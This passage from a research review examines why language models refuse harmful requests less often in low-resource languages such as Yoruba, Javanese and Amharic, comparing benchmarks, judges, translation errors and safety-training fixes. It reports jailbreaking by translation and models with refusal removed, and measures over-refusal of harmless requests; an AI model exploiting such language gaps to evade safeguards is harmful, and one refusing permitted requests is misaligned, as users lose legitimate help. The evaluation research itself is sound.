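In English, d, g and t are zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that r is 1.5, b is 0.5 and a is 1. The bracket is then 1, so the model answers safely 73% of the time. In Javanese, suppose that d is −0.2, g is 0.3 and t is 0.5. The bracket is 1.3 − 1.3 = 0, so the chance of a safe answer falls to 50%. Half of the drop in the bracket comes from the prompt-specific gap, t. A developer could check the translation of that prompt or add training examples like it.

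Either g or t can explain the same results. If every prompt is harder in Javanese, the cause could be the language or 315 separate gaps. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues fixed the scale using 40 prompts whose difficulty varied relatively little between languages, and they assumed that most of the other gaps were close to zero. The estimates depend partly on these choices.

The prompt-specific gaps were most common in the two languages with the least text. The gap exceeded the language's general effect for 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. Large gaps were more common for physical crimes such as theft than for abstract harms such as discrimination. A model can therefore be safer in Swahili than in English on average and still fail on particular subjects only in Swahili. Answers also varied more from run to run in low-resource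 languages, so asking each question only once gives less reliable results in those languages.

### Four West African languages

Neither MultiJail nor XSafety was designed around West African languages. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, wrote harmful requests directly in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on them:

| Language | Refusals | Share of English refusals lost, by the paper's formula |
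|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | – |
| Yoruba | about 55% | 39% |
| Igbo | about 50% | 44% |
| Hausa | about 40% | 56% |
| Igala | about 35% | 61% |

The last column is 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English). The paper reports lower scores, such as 0.55 for Igala, because it subtracts the language's refusal rate from the English rate.

The test had only 14 prompts per language. If the model refused five of the 14 in Igala, its true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 61%, at 95% confidence. The ranking of the four languages may therefore be due to chance, although Faruna takes it as evidence that models are less safe in languages with less training data.

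Two design choices make the gap with English hard to interpret. The English prompts are direct requests for harmful information, while the prompts in other languages frame the request as history, folklore or role-play, which can make models less likely to refuse in any language. Faruna concludes that language matters more than framing but gives no refusal rates for framed English prompts. The software also detects refusals mainly by English phrases, so it could count a polite refusal in Yoruba as a harmful answer.

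*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that single requests translated into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu were ineffective at jailbreaking five commercial assistants, but longer conversations were more effective.

### One model, four results

The effect of method on the results is easiest to see when several teams test the same model. Four studies include Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024.

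*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used a small safety classifier to label the model's answers to 75 prompts per language. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) counted refusals in English and 11 other languages. *Lumen-bench* (2026) gave models software tools and recorded whether they carried out harmful actions. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) translated the answers to 572 harmful prompts back into English and counted how often the model complied.

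| Study | What it counted | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | Answers labelled unsafe | Yoruba, about 9% |
| *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* | Unsafe requests not refused | Bengali, 19.4%; Turkish, 30.5% |
| *Lumen-bench* | Harmful actions carried out | Hindi, 40.2% |
| *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* | Harmful requests complied with | Yoruba, 82.9% |

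The first three rates were 0%, 2.5% and 1.2% in English, so those studies all found the model less safe in other languages. But the two Yoruba figures differ by a factor of nine. Those two studies used different prompts and measured different outcomes. A rambling answer that neither refuses nor contains anything dangerous could count as compliance in one study and as safe in the other. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) advises evaluators to interpret refusals separately from unsafe compliance. The small classifier used for the 9% figure may also have missed harmful content in Yoruba.

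### Answers that are safe by accident

A model that misunderstands a harmful request may give a safe answer by accident. *MSTS* (2025) counted such answers separately in a test of models that read both images and text. One open model, MiniCPM-2.6, gave unsafe answers 3.0% of the time in English and 7.5% on average in ten other languages. The gap in accidentally safe answers was much larger, at 5.0% in English and 47.8% in the other languages. Only about 45% of its non-English answers were deliberately safe, compared with 92% in English. On the same prompts, GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers in any language, and 7.0% of its answers were accidentally safe both in English and in the other languages.

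*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and found something similar. When a model understood little, it seemed safe mostly because it failed to engage with the request. In Yoruba, poor comprehension limited the models' answers more than safety training did.

A model could look safer in low-resource languages than in English just because it doesn't understand the prompts. Zhang and colleagues checked the Grok models for this accidental safety and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of responses. After they corrected for those responses, the unsafe rate in English was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher than in the low-resource languages. This check would catch a model that said it couldn't read the prompt, but it might miss one that misread the request and refused anyway.

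As models improve in a language, they should less often give safe responses by accident. Their measured safety could then fall even if their safety training hasn't changed.

### Translations that change the request

Most studies translate their prompts from English, which can change what the prompts ask for. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) had a language model check 296 translated requests in each of four lower-resource languages. Translation fully preserved the meaning and the harmful intent in 96.6% of cases for Haitian Creole, 91.2% for Swahili, 88.5% for Lao and 74.0% for Igbo.

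Translation errors can make a model look either more or less safe than it is. If a translated request loses its harmful intent, a model may reasonably answer it. A study that counts refusals would record this as a failure, while one that checks for dangerous content would record a safe answer. In Igbo, such errors could affect up to 26% of the requests, which is as large as many of the reported gaps.

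MultiJail's translations have errors too, although human translators produced them. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions, and the raters found notable problems in 11% of the prompts. One prompt about starting a car without its key had been translated as being about warming the car up. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps, but six of the 50 largest gaps came from severe mistranslations. No native speakers rated the Swahili or Javanese versions, and those two languages had the most gaps.

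The scenarios in *Lumen-bench* were originally written in Portuguese, so poor translation into Portuguese cannot explain how models behaved in that language. With a system prompt that stressed ethics, 14 of 30 models carried out harmful actions more often in Portuguese than in English, five did so less often, and the other 11 did so equally often. However, Portuguese has a great deal of digital text, so it is not a low-resource language. With a neutral system prompt, the increase over English was significant only in Hindi and Spanish.

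### Judges that cannot read the answers

Researchers usually have a language model decide whether an answer is harmful, and that model may itself be weak in the language. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026) judged the same responses twice, once in the original language and once after translating them into English. For Claude Sonnet in Yoruba, the share of attacks judged successful fell from 41.9% to 14.3% after translation. The difference must come from the judge or the translation, but the comparison cannot show which.

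Automatic judges also have trouble in languages with plenty of text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes, led by Singapore's, used more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. The judges disagreed with human experts most in Japanese and Telugu.

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's judgements with those of two human evaluators, using only 30 answers per language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.96 in English, 0.74 in Javanese and 0.73 in Bengali. It was 1.0 in Swahili, but the evaluators read the Swahili answers through Google Translate.

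### Which models and which languages?

Some newer models show little or no gap, at least in widely used tests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 on 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect average scores, to two decimal places, in English and across all four languages. The other 12 models averaged 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English, though three of them scored slightly higher. These differences understate the gap between English and the other languages because the four-language average includes English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four, so its average in the other three was about 0.49.

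Perfect scores on one test, like those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, don't show whether a model would do equally well in languages outside the test or on harder requests.

Small open models vary much more between languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) gives these figures for Llama 3.2 1B, each based on 313 prompts:

| Language | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| English | 1.9% |
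| Vietnamese | 9.9% |
| Chinese | 19.5% |
| Thai | 22.0% |
| Indonesian | 33.2% |
| Hebrew | 34.8% |
| Japanese | 47.6% |
| Bengali | 57.2% |

This model was less safe in Japanese than in Thai or Hebrew, even though Japanese is one of the most common languages on the web. The amount of text available online in a language is therefore a poor guide to how safe a particular model is in that language. How much of that text the developers used, and which languages they chose for alignment training, may matter more.

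### Refusing harmless requests

Studies that measure only how often a model refuses unsafe prompts can miss a decline in its ability to tell them from safe ones. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe prompts about as often in the other languages as in English. But it also refused 13.0% to 23.7% of the safe prompts in those languages, compared with 6.4% in English, so it was less able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

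Aziz and colleagues found that when models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, they often still answer harmless ones, so the drop in refusals is not just a general failure to follow instructions.

Some prompts in the test sets are not clearly harmful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 English prompts in MultiJail, and it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless, including one about how to protect a credit card from criminals. Refusing these prompts raises a model's safety score when it shouldn't. The study also had no matched set of harmless prompts, so it can't show whether Grok was better at recognising harm in Bengali or refused more of everything.

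### Are the languages with the worst labels the least safe?

No published study appears to have tested whether label quality and safety gaps are correlated. Researchers have audited corpora in some languages and measured refusals in others, with little overlap. MultiJail's nine languages other than English include Korean, Thai and Bengali, whose distinctive scripts make them fairly easy to identify. MultiJail includes none of the languages whose corpora did worst in the audits, such as Oromo, Wolof and Bosnian. Safety research is scarce even for widely spoken languages other than English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), a review of nearly 300 papers, found about a tenth as much research on Mandarin as on English.

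The few languages that appear in both kinds of study don't follow a simple pattern. Japanese is easy to identify, but *All Languages Matter* lists it among the three least safe languages, and Llama 3.2 1B also did badly in Japanese. Yoruba's labels were fairly accurate in the audits described earlier, yet Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba in one test. Most of the six models in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* refused less often in both Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a language that identifiers often confuse with English. Accurate labels therefore don't guarantee safe answers, but these cases are too few to rule out a correlation across many languages.

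A better test would compare bypass rates across Migone's 78 languages with the precision and recall of language identification for each language, using those that also appear in a benchmark such as CommonLID. The analysis would have to control for the amount of text in each language and for translation quality. Translation systems learn partly from web text sorted by language identifiers, so bad labels could lead to garbled test prompts. The labels would then correlate with unsafe answers even if they had no effect on the model being tested.

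The amount of text available in a language is hard to measure accurately. Like Aziz and colleagues, *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl. Those shares come from automatic language labels, so wrong labels can make a language look better or worse resourced than it is. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which compares African languages' coverage in datasets with model performance, cautions that one of its results is "highly dependent on Language ID used".

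Testing whether training coverage explains safety gaps would require a breakdown of each model's training data by language. Outsiders don't have that breakdown for the commercial models that Zhang and colleagues tested. They could get it for an open model such as Apertus, but it would rely on GlotLID's labels, so people who read each language would first have to check a sample of its corpus.

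## Does the gap arise in pretraining or in alignment training?

Wrong language labels would matter most to safety if the gap between languages arises in pretraining, because developers sort the most text by language for that stage. *The Language Barrier* makes the main argument that it does, but its own measurements show the gap appearing in alignment training. In 2026, two teams greatly reduced the gap during alignment training, without new pretraining. Their methods worked less well in some of the languages in which models are least proficient, so a lack of pretraining text probably explains part of the problem.

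### The experiment behind the pretraining explanation

The researchers translated harmful English requests into 18 languages, put them to GPT-4 and translated its answers back into English. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into harmful ones, harmless ones (refusals) and irrelevant ones, which missed the point of the request. The paper reports two rates:

harmful rate = harmful answers ÷ (harmful + harmless answers)

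following rate = 1 − (irrelevant answers ÷ all answers)

| Language | Harmful rate | Following rate |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 38% | 72% |
| Javanese | 34% | 79% |
| Hausa | 32% | 76% |
| Maori | 32% | 74% |
| Kamba | 28% | 65% |
| Luo | 28% | 75% |
| Urdu | 27% | 72% |
| Armenian | 26% | 82% |
| Mongolian | 25% | 72% |
| Nine high-resource languages | 0–2% | 98–100% |

The nine low-resource languages in the table average a harmful rate of 30% and a following rate of 74%, but the paper's text gives 35% and 80%. The table does not include English.

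To find out where the gap arises, the team used Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released both with and without alignment training. They also aligned the unaligned version themselves, using HH-RLHF examples translated into every test language. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning alone and another with supervised fine-tuning followed by training with a reward model. The tests covered five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu).

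| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Meta's own alignment | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| The same, then a reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |

The paper also reports the improvement from each method, but its figures for high-resource languages are three points too large. It lists a 44.8-point improvement for Meta's alignment, but the rate fell by 41.8 points. The team seems to have mistakenly subtracted from the low-resource starting point of 80.4%.

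### How can pretraining cause a gap that appears later?

Before alignment, Llama 2 rarely refused in any language, so its poor grasp of Igbo made little difference to its harmful rate. Alignment training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If the model understands Igbo too poorly to tell which requests are harmful, it can't learn this well in Igbo, and its harmful rate falls less there than in languages it understands better.

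*The Language Barrier* supports this explanation with three results. The gap appeared even though the supervised training used equal amounts of data in each language. Training on English alone cut the harmful rate in English from 86% to 43%, while training on Kamba alone barely changed the rate in Kamba, from 74% to 75%. The reward model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

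However, equal amounts of data may still differ in quality. The team used a fairly small translation model, and if it garbled the Kamba examples, Llama 2 may have learned little from them however well it handled Kamba. Bad translations could also have kept the reward model from distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The paper acknowledges that translation errors may have affected its evaluation, but they could have affected the training too. Meta has not disclosed which languages its own safety data covered, so the 21-point gap may simply reflect a lack of safety data in Hausa or Igbo.

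The team tested pretraining directly once, by repeating the supervised fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. The harmful rate fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in high-resource ones, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. According to the paper, ALMA's low-resource text came from FLORES-200. That benchmark has only about 2,000 sentences per language, so the test is weak evidence of what a large amount of extra text would do.

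The harmful rate also leaves out irrelevant answers, which were very common. Meta's aligned version of Llama 2 followed 90.8% of the requests in high-resource languages and 36.8% in low-resource ones. Multiplying the two rates for each language shows what it did with all the requests:

| Answers from Meta's aligned Llama 2 | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 32% | 21% |
| Refused | 58% | 16% |
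| Irrelevant | 9% | 63% |

By this measure, the aligned Llama 2 model was less likely to give a harmful answer in the low-resource languages, mainly because it often failed to answer the request at all. GPT-4 still gave harmful answers to about 22% of all requests in low-resource languages, compared with under 1% in high-resource ones. Llama 2 was therefore a poor stand-in for GPT-4, whose gap the team wanted to explain. Its results show that a model can be too weak in a language for alignment training to have much effect, but GPT-4 understood most requests in the same languages.

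### The "pre-training bottleneck"

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) develops the explanation into a general theory. It is a position paper based on a review of 207 studies, only 18 of which tested low-resource languages in any depth. Lucas and colleagues argue that a shortage of pretraining text leaves reward models unable to judge answers in these languages, so the language model has nothing to learn from during later alignment training.

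A reward model learns from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. If it gives them scores r(better) and r(worse), its loss on the pair is:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

As before, σ turns a number into a probability. The loss is 0.31 if the better answer scores one point higher, and 0.69 if the model can't distinguish the answers and scores them equally. Alignment training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers, which doesn't help when the scores are no better than chance.

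This mechanism is sound, but the evidence that it operates widely is limited. The accuracy of 49–50% comes from *The Language Barrier*, which tested five low-resource languages with reward models of a single size. Lucas and colleagues write that reward models stay at chance regardless of scale. But they also cite *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which tested reward models in 23 languages other than English and found a much smaller problem. The largest drop from English was about 13%, and the ten best models all stayed above chance in every language, with a lowest score of 57.5% for one model in Persian. The benchmark does not include Hausa, Igbo or Kamba, so it does not test the result for those languages.

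Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use a reward model, so a failing reward model also can't explain the gap after that stage. In Llama 2, the gap was slightly larger after supervised fine-tuning than after reward-model training.

Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their main figures rest largely on *The Language Barrier* and need independent replication. They also misattribute some of the other figures they borrow. They credit another team with finding that cross-lingual training with a reward model improved safety by only 2.4% in low-resource languages, but this matches the fall from 80.4% to 78.0% in the table above. They cite *The Language Barrier* for their opening claim about what GPT-5 will write in Javanese, but that study came out before GPT-5 and tested GPT-4.

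### An experiment on English dialects

Lucas and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They tested 20 safety classifiers, which label text as harmful or harmless, on 50 dialects of English. This design rules out several rival explanations because the dialects share a script and much of their pretraining text with standard American English, and the test needs no translation.

Without extra training, the best classifier was right 82.8% of the time in standard American English, 67.1% on average across the dialects, and 55.6% in White Zimbabwean English. Showing the classifiers eight examples cut the average gap to 1.8 points, mostly because their accuracy in standard English fell to 67.7%. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and cut the gap to 0.2 points or less. But the rate at which the classifiers missed harmful text still differed by 5.6 to 6.4 points for six dialects,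 including Jamaican and Nigerian English.

The team takes this last difference as evidence that alignment training cannot fully make up for gaps in pretraining. But fine-tuning removed nearly all of the gap in accuracy, which suggests that later training can largely make up for them. The experiment never varied the pretraining text, so it can't show that pretraining caused the remaining difference. In one passage, the team attributes that difference to the alignment objective, which is hard to reconcile with a bottleneck in pretraining. The classifiers also only had to label text, while a chatbot has to decide how to respond to it.

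### What would refute the theory?

Lucas and colleagues name three findings that would refute their theory, including a reward model trained only on high-resource languages that does equally well on the low-resource languages in M-RewardBench. The closest evidence, from *mR3* (2025), slightly favours the theory. Reward models trained only on English did best on an English benchmark but fell behind on multilingual ones. Multilingual training narrowed the difference, and the best model reached an average accuracy of about 85%. These results don't test the theory where it matters most, because M-RewardBench leaves out the languages for which reward models appeared to be guessing.

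Another refutation would be a better tokenizer that closed the accuracy gap by itself. The paper cites no such test.

The remaining condition is that Lucas and colleagues' theory would fail if ordinary training with a reward model, "without pre-training intervention", reduced harm as much as safety context distillation does. They recommend building safety context distillation into pretraining and say it reduces harm by 78–89% across languages, but the developers who reported these reductions did not use it in pretraining.

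### Safety context distillation happened in fine-tuning

*Aya Model* (2024) describes an open model for 101 languages. The team took harmful requests, translated them where necessary and gave them to an early version of Aya, along with a preamble with instructions to be safe. They then paired the model's refusals with the original requests, leaving out the preamble. A model trained on these pairs learns to refuse without the preamble. The team added the pairs to Aya's fine-tuning data with a weight of 3%.

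Before this training, human annotators judged that Aya gave harmful answers to 89–90% of requests in English, Arabic and Hindi. Afterwards, the figure was 4–11%. GPT-4, which judged more languages, put the original rate at 71% in Scottish Gaelic and 65% in Zulu. These rates were probably lower because Aya was worse at writing useful answers in those languages. After training, the rates ranged from 1% in English and Chinese to about 10% in Scottish Gaelic.

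Lucas and colleagues report reductions of 85 percentage points in high-resource languages and 78 in low-resource ones. The second figure can't be right for Zulu or Scottish Gaelic, where the original rates were below 78%. It fits Hindi, where annotators found that the rate fell from about 89% to 11%. The method's success in Scottish Gaelic is evidence against the theory it was meant to support, because it shows that fine-tuning can greatly improve safety in a language with little text.

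Pretraining may still explain why the method worked so much better for Aya than fine-tuning did for Llama 2. Aya started from mT5, whose pretraining text included Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, while Llama 2 was pretrained mostly on English. mT5's text came from mC4, in which many of the small corpora contained a lot of text in other languages. Safety training evidently still worked in at least some small languages despite these labelling errors.

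The training lowered Aya's scores on general tests by 0.2 to 3.2 points. The team read Aya's answers to harmless requests in English and Turkish and found only one arguable refusal, but they didn't check Zulu or Scottish Gaelic.

### Safety data from templates

Larger experiments followed in 2026. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes a way to produce safety data in many languages without asking a language model to translate openly harmful text, which it might refuse. The software replaces the harmful words in an English request with labelled slots, such as "illicit substance", and translates the resulting template. It then fills the slots with harmful or harmless terms in the new language. Because the harmful and harmless requests have nearly the same wording, a model has to learn more than which phrasings to refuse.

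The team made training data in 44 languages and test data in 60. They fine-tuned four aligned models on a mixture of safety examples and general ones, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one without a separate reward model. Most of the pairs taught the models to answer harmless requests. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs had this purpose, because after fine-tuning the model seldom complied with a harmful request and so supplied few harmful answers to reject. These are the results for three of the four models:

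| Model | Harmful requests answered in English, before / after | Harmful requests answered in 60 languages, before / after | Harmless requests refused in 60 languages, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 5.5% / 0.9% | 10.3% / 1.4% | 10.3% / 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% / 0.2% | 15.9% / 2.0% | 4.5% / 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1.3% / 0.3% | 21.5% / 2.9% | 2.7% / 19.8% |

The difference between English and the 60-language average shrank from 4.8 to 0.5 points for Apertus, from 6.0 to 1.8 for Llama and from 20.2 to 2.6 for Olmo. Judges from another model family agreed only moderately with the main judge about which answers were harmful, but their ratings of samples from Apertus and Llama also showed large drops.

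Only Apertus also became more helpful with harmless requests. The fourth model, a newer version of Apertus, improved in the same way. The share of harmless requests it refused fell from 23.2% to 6.0%, and the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 2.3% to 1.3%. Olmo refused about seven times as many harmless requests as before, so part of its improvement came from refusing more of everything. The refusal rates for harmless requests may be too high, because human raters agreed that only 65% of those requests were harmless. The training also reduced some general ability, as Llama's score on a mathematics test fell from 84.0 to 68.5.

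### Where the gains faded

Sixteen of the 60 test languages were not in the training data, and most of them improved almost as much as the others. In 14 of the 16, Apertus ended up answering no more than 2.1% of harmful requests. These included Irish, Maltese and Luxembourgish, which have fairly little text online. The two exceptions were Hausa and Zulu:

| Language | In the safety training data? | Harmful requests Apertus answered, before / after |
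|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% / 1.3% |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% / 1.2% |
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9% / 1.4% |
| Zulu | No | 12.4% / 9.7% |
| Hausa | No | 11.1% / 6.9% |

Apertus started out less safe in Amharic, Yoruba and Swahili than in Zulu or Hausa, but became much safer in those three languages when it had safety examples in them. This suggests that safety data in a language matters most when safety training in other languages carries over to it poorly. Five languages are too few to be sure, and the pattern was weaker for Llama.

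Olmo's results show the limits of such data. Its training data also included Amharic, but after training it answered 23.1% of harmful requests in Amharic, up from 5.8%. It may have answered few at first only because it understood so little Amharic, and then begun to answer more requests without learning which ones to refuse. In Swahili, it answered only 1.0% of harmful requests after training, but it refused 45.1% of harmless ones, up from 0.3%.

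Olmo's developers selected its web text with an English identifier, while Apertus pretrained on 1,811 languages. After its safety training, Apertus refused 10.5% of harmless requests in Swahili. Its broader pretraining may have helped it tell harmful and harmless requests apart, as the pretraining explanation predicts. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Olmo trained on a smaller sample of the safety data. Apertus's refusals of harmless requests in Yoruba also rose from none to 27.3% after training, though some single-language rates rest on fewer than 30 answers that the judge could score.

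### Does English safety data carry over?

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) kept the model the same and varied the languages of the safety data. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose internal calculations other developers had altered to remove the ability to refuse requests. They then used DPO to train these models on RefusEU, a new dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one. Their lower-resource languages were Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

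| Safety training | Unsafe answers from 8B model: high-resource / lower-resource | Unsafe answers from 70B model: high-resource / lower-resource |
|---|---|---|
| None, with refusal removed | 59.8% / 59.0% | 67.2% / 68.7% |
| Meta's own alignment | 2.0% / 18.5% | 1.6% / 4.4% |
| English only | 1.8% / 3.3% | 1.2% / 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% / 3.9% | 0.6% / 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% / 6.0% | 0.2% / 0.8% |
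| All except English | 1.4% / 2.9% | 1.2% / 2.9% |

For the 70B model, the gap was 7.9 points after training in English and 0.6 points after training in all 12 languages. Both versions started from the same model, so a difference in pretraining can't explain the smaller gap. The amount of safety data might explain it, because the 12-language set had 12 times as many examples.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English data is not enough, but their results support this only for the larger model. The 8B model was safer in the lower-resource languages after training in English alone than after training in all 12 languages. However, it often replied in English, and the share of its answers in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

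The team also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with the same number of examples. After training in English, it gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests. After training in Latvian, it gave unsafe answers to 8.1% of Latvian requests and 35.0% of English ones. English examples therefore worked slightly better for Latvian than Latvian ones did. This fits the idea that a model learns less from safety examples in a language it knows less well, although poor translation or generation could also have made the Latvian examples worse.

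RefusEU teaches only refusals, and the main results don't include how often the trained model refuses harmless requests. Its scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed, but such a test would not show whether it refuses harmless questions about crime. *How I Aligned Your Model* later used MultiJail to test a public version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on RefusEU. The model gave no unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, compared with 4.3% for Meta's version. The training had therefore increased refusals in languages from well outside Europe, but the result doesn't show whether the model could still tell which requests to refuse.

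### Which cause fits the evidence best?

A lack of safety data is the best-supported cause of the gap in languages that a model already understands fairly well. In the template and RefusEU experiments, changing the safety data greatly changed each model's gap, even though its pretraining and tokenizer stayed the same. Developers can therefore remove most of the gap in many languages without repeating pretraining. However, this doesn't prove that missing safety data caused the original gap, because extra training can also compensate for a weakness that began earlier.

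A lack of pretraining text better explains the gap that remains in the languages models know least. This explanation fits Llama 2's irrelevant answers, Olmo's failure in Amharic and its many harmless refusals in Swahili. Studies of models' internal signals are a more direct way to check whether models fail to recognise harmful requests in these languages.

The effects of tokenization are hard to separate from those of having little training text. A tokenizer built mainly from English would split Amharic, which has its own script, into many small pieces, and the same model would usually have been trained on little Amharic. None of these experiments changed the tokenizer alone. Lucas and colleagues argue that fragmented words make a model's answers less coherent, but that fragmentation doesn't explain why reward models fail in training. They don't test this claim, and fragmentation could affect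 reward models too, because they have to process the same fragments.

Poor language labels could contribute by leaving a model with less genuine text in a language than its developers believed, but none of these studies measured them. The template experiment happens to include Bosnian, whose web corpora are among the worst labelled. Before the extra training, the models answered about as many harmful requests in Bosnian as in its close relatives:

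| Model | Bosnian | Croatian | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.1% | 11.3% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 31.0% | 32.3% | 32.1% |

Most of the mislabelled text in Bosnian corpora is Serbian, which probably teaches a model nearly as much about Bosnian as Bosnian text would. Mislabelling could do more harm when it fills a corpus with an unrelated language or junk, as happened with Oromo, but Oromo was not among the 60 languages.

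## Do models fail to recognise harm, or fail to refuse it?

If a model learned too little Swahili in pretraining to understand it, its activations (the lists of numbers each layer computes for each token) should be much the same for harmful and harmless requests in Swahili. Researchers can check this in open models. If the activations differ and the model still complies with the harmful requests, the failure lies somewhere between recognising harm and refusing it, and more Swahili text might not fix it.

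Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness and refusal as distinct directions in their activations. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the request. So a model can in principle recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it.

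### Harm that shows up inside the model

Aziz and colleagues tested whether this happens in low-resource languages. They gave three models harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages, ten of them high-resource and six low-resource by share of Common Crawl. The fall in harmful refusal reported earlier, from 87.9% to 43.9%, averages over very different models:

| Model | Harmful refusal, high-resource | Harmful refusal, low-resource | Harmless refusal, low-resource |
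|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 13.5% |

In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals had nothing to do with harm.

The team then looked for harm in the activations. At one layer, they took the activations for the last token of each request and averaged them separately for harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-resource languages. The harmfulness direction v is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of one:

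v = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ length of that difference

A request x with activations h(x) then gets a harmfulness score, which is how far it lies along that direction:

s(x) = h(x)·v

The AUC measures separation as the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 for most of the 23 languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were well above chance. The direction came only from high-resource languages, yet it also separated harmful from harmless requests in languages where the models seldom refused.

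But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that harmful requests in English average 8, harmless ones average 2, and the model tends to refuse above 5. If the averages in Swahili are 4 and 1, the two are still easy to tell apart, but most harmful requests score below 5. The AUC does not measure this shortfall, because it depends only on the order of the scores. When Aziz and colleagues artificially raised the scores, refusals increased, and low-resource languages needed a larger increase than high-resource ones.

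### Moving the threshold

Aziz and colleagues based their repair on this finding. They trained a simple classifier on activations from high-resource languages, then reset its threshold for each low-resource language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. As the model answers, the method strengthens the harmfulness signal if the classifier labels the request harmful and suppresses it otherwise, without changing the model's weights.

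Selectivity is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, in percentage points. The new method reached a selectivity of 54.5, while two existing methods, CAST and AdaSteer, reached 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data. The unmodified models already scored 34.0, so neither existing method improved on them, and comparing against those two makes the new method look a little better than it is.

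| Model | Unmodified | Threshold set on high-resource languages only | Threshold reset with 32 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |

A gain of about 20 points from 64 examples would be unlikely if the model could not recognise harm at all. Llama needed the local examples, because the high-resource threshold made it worse. But refusal of harmful requests rose only to 67.2%, still far below the high-resource rate.

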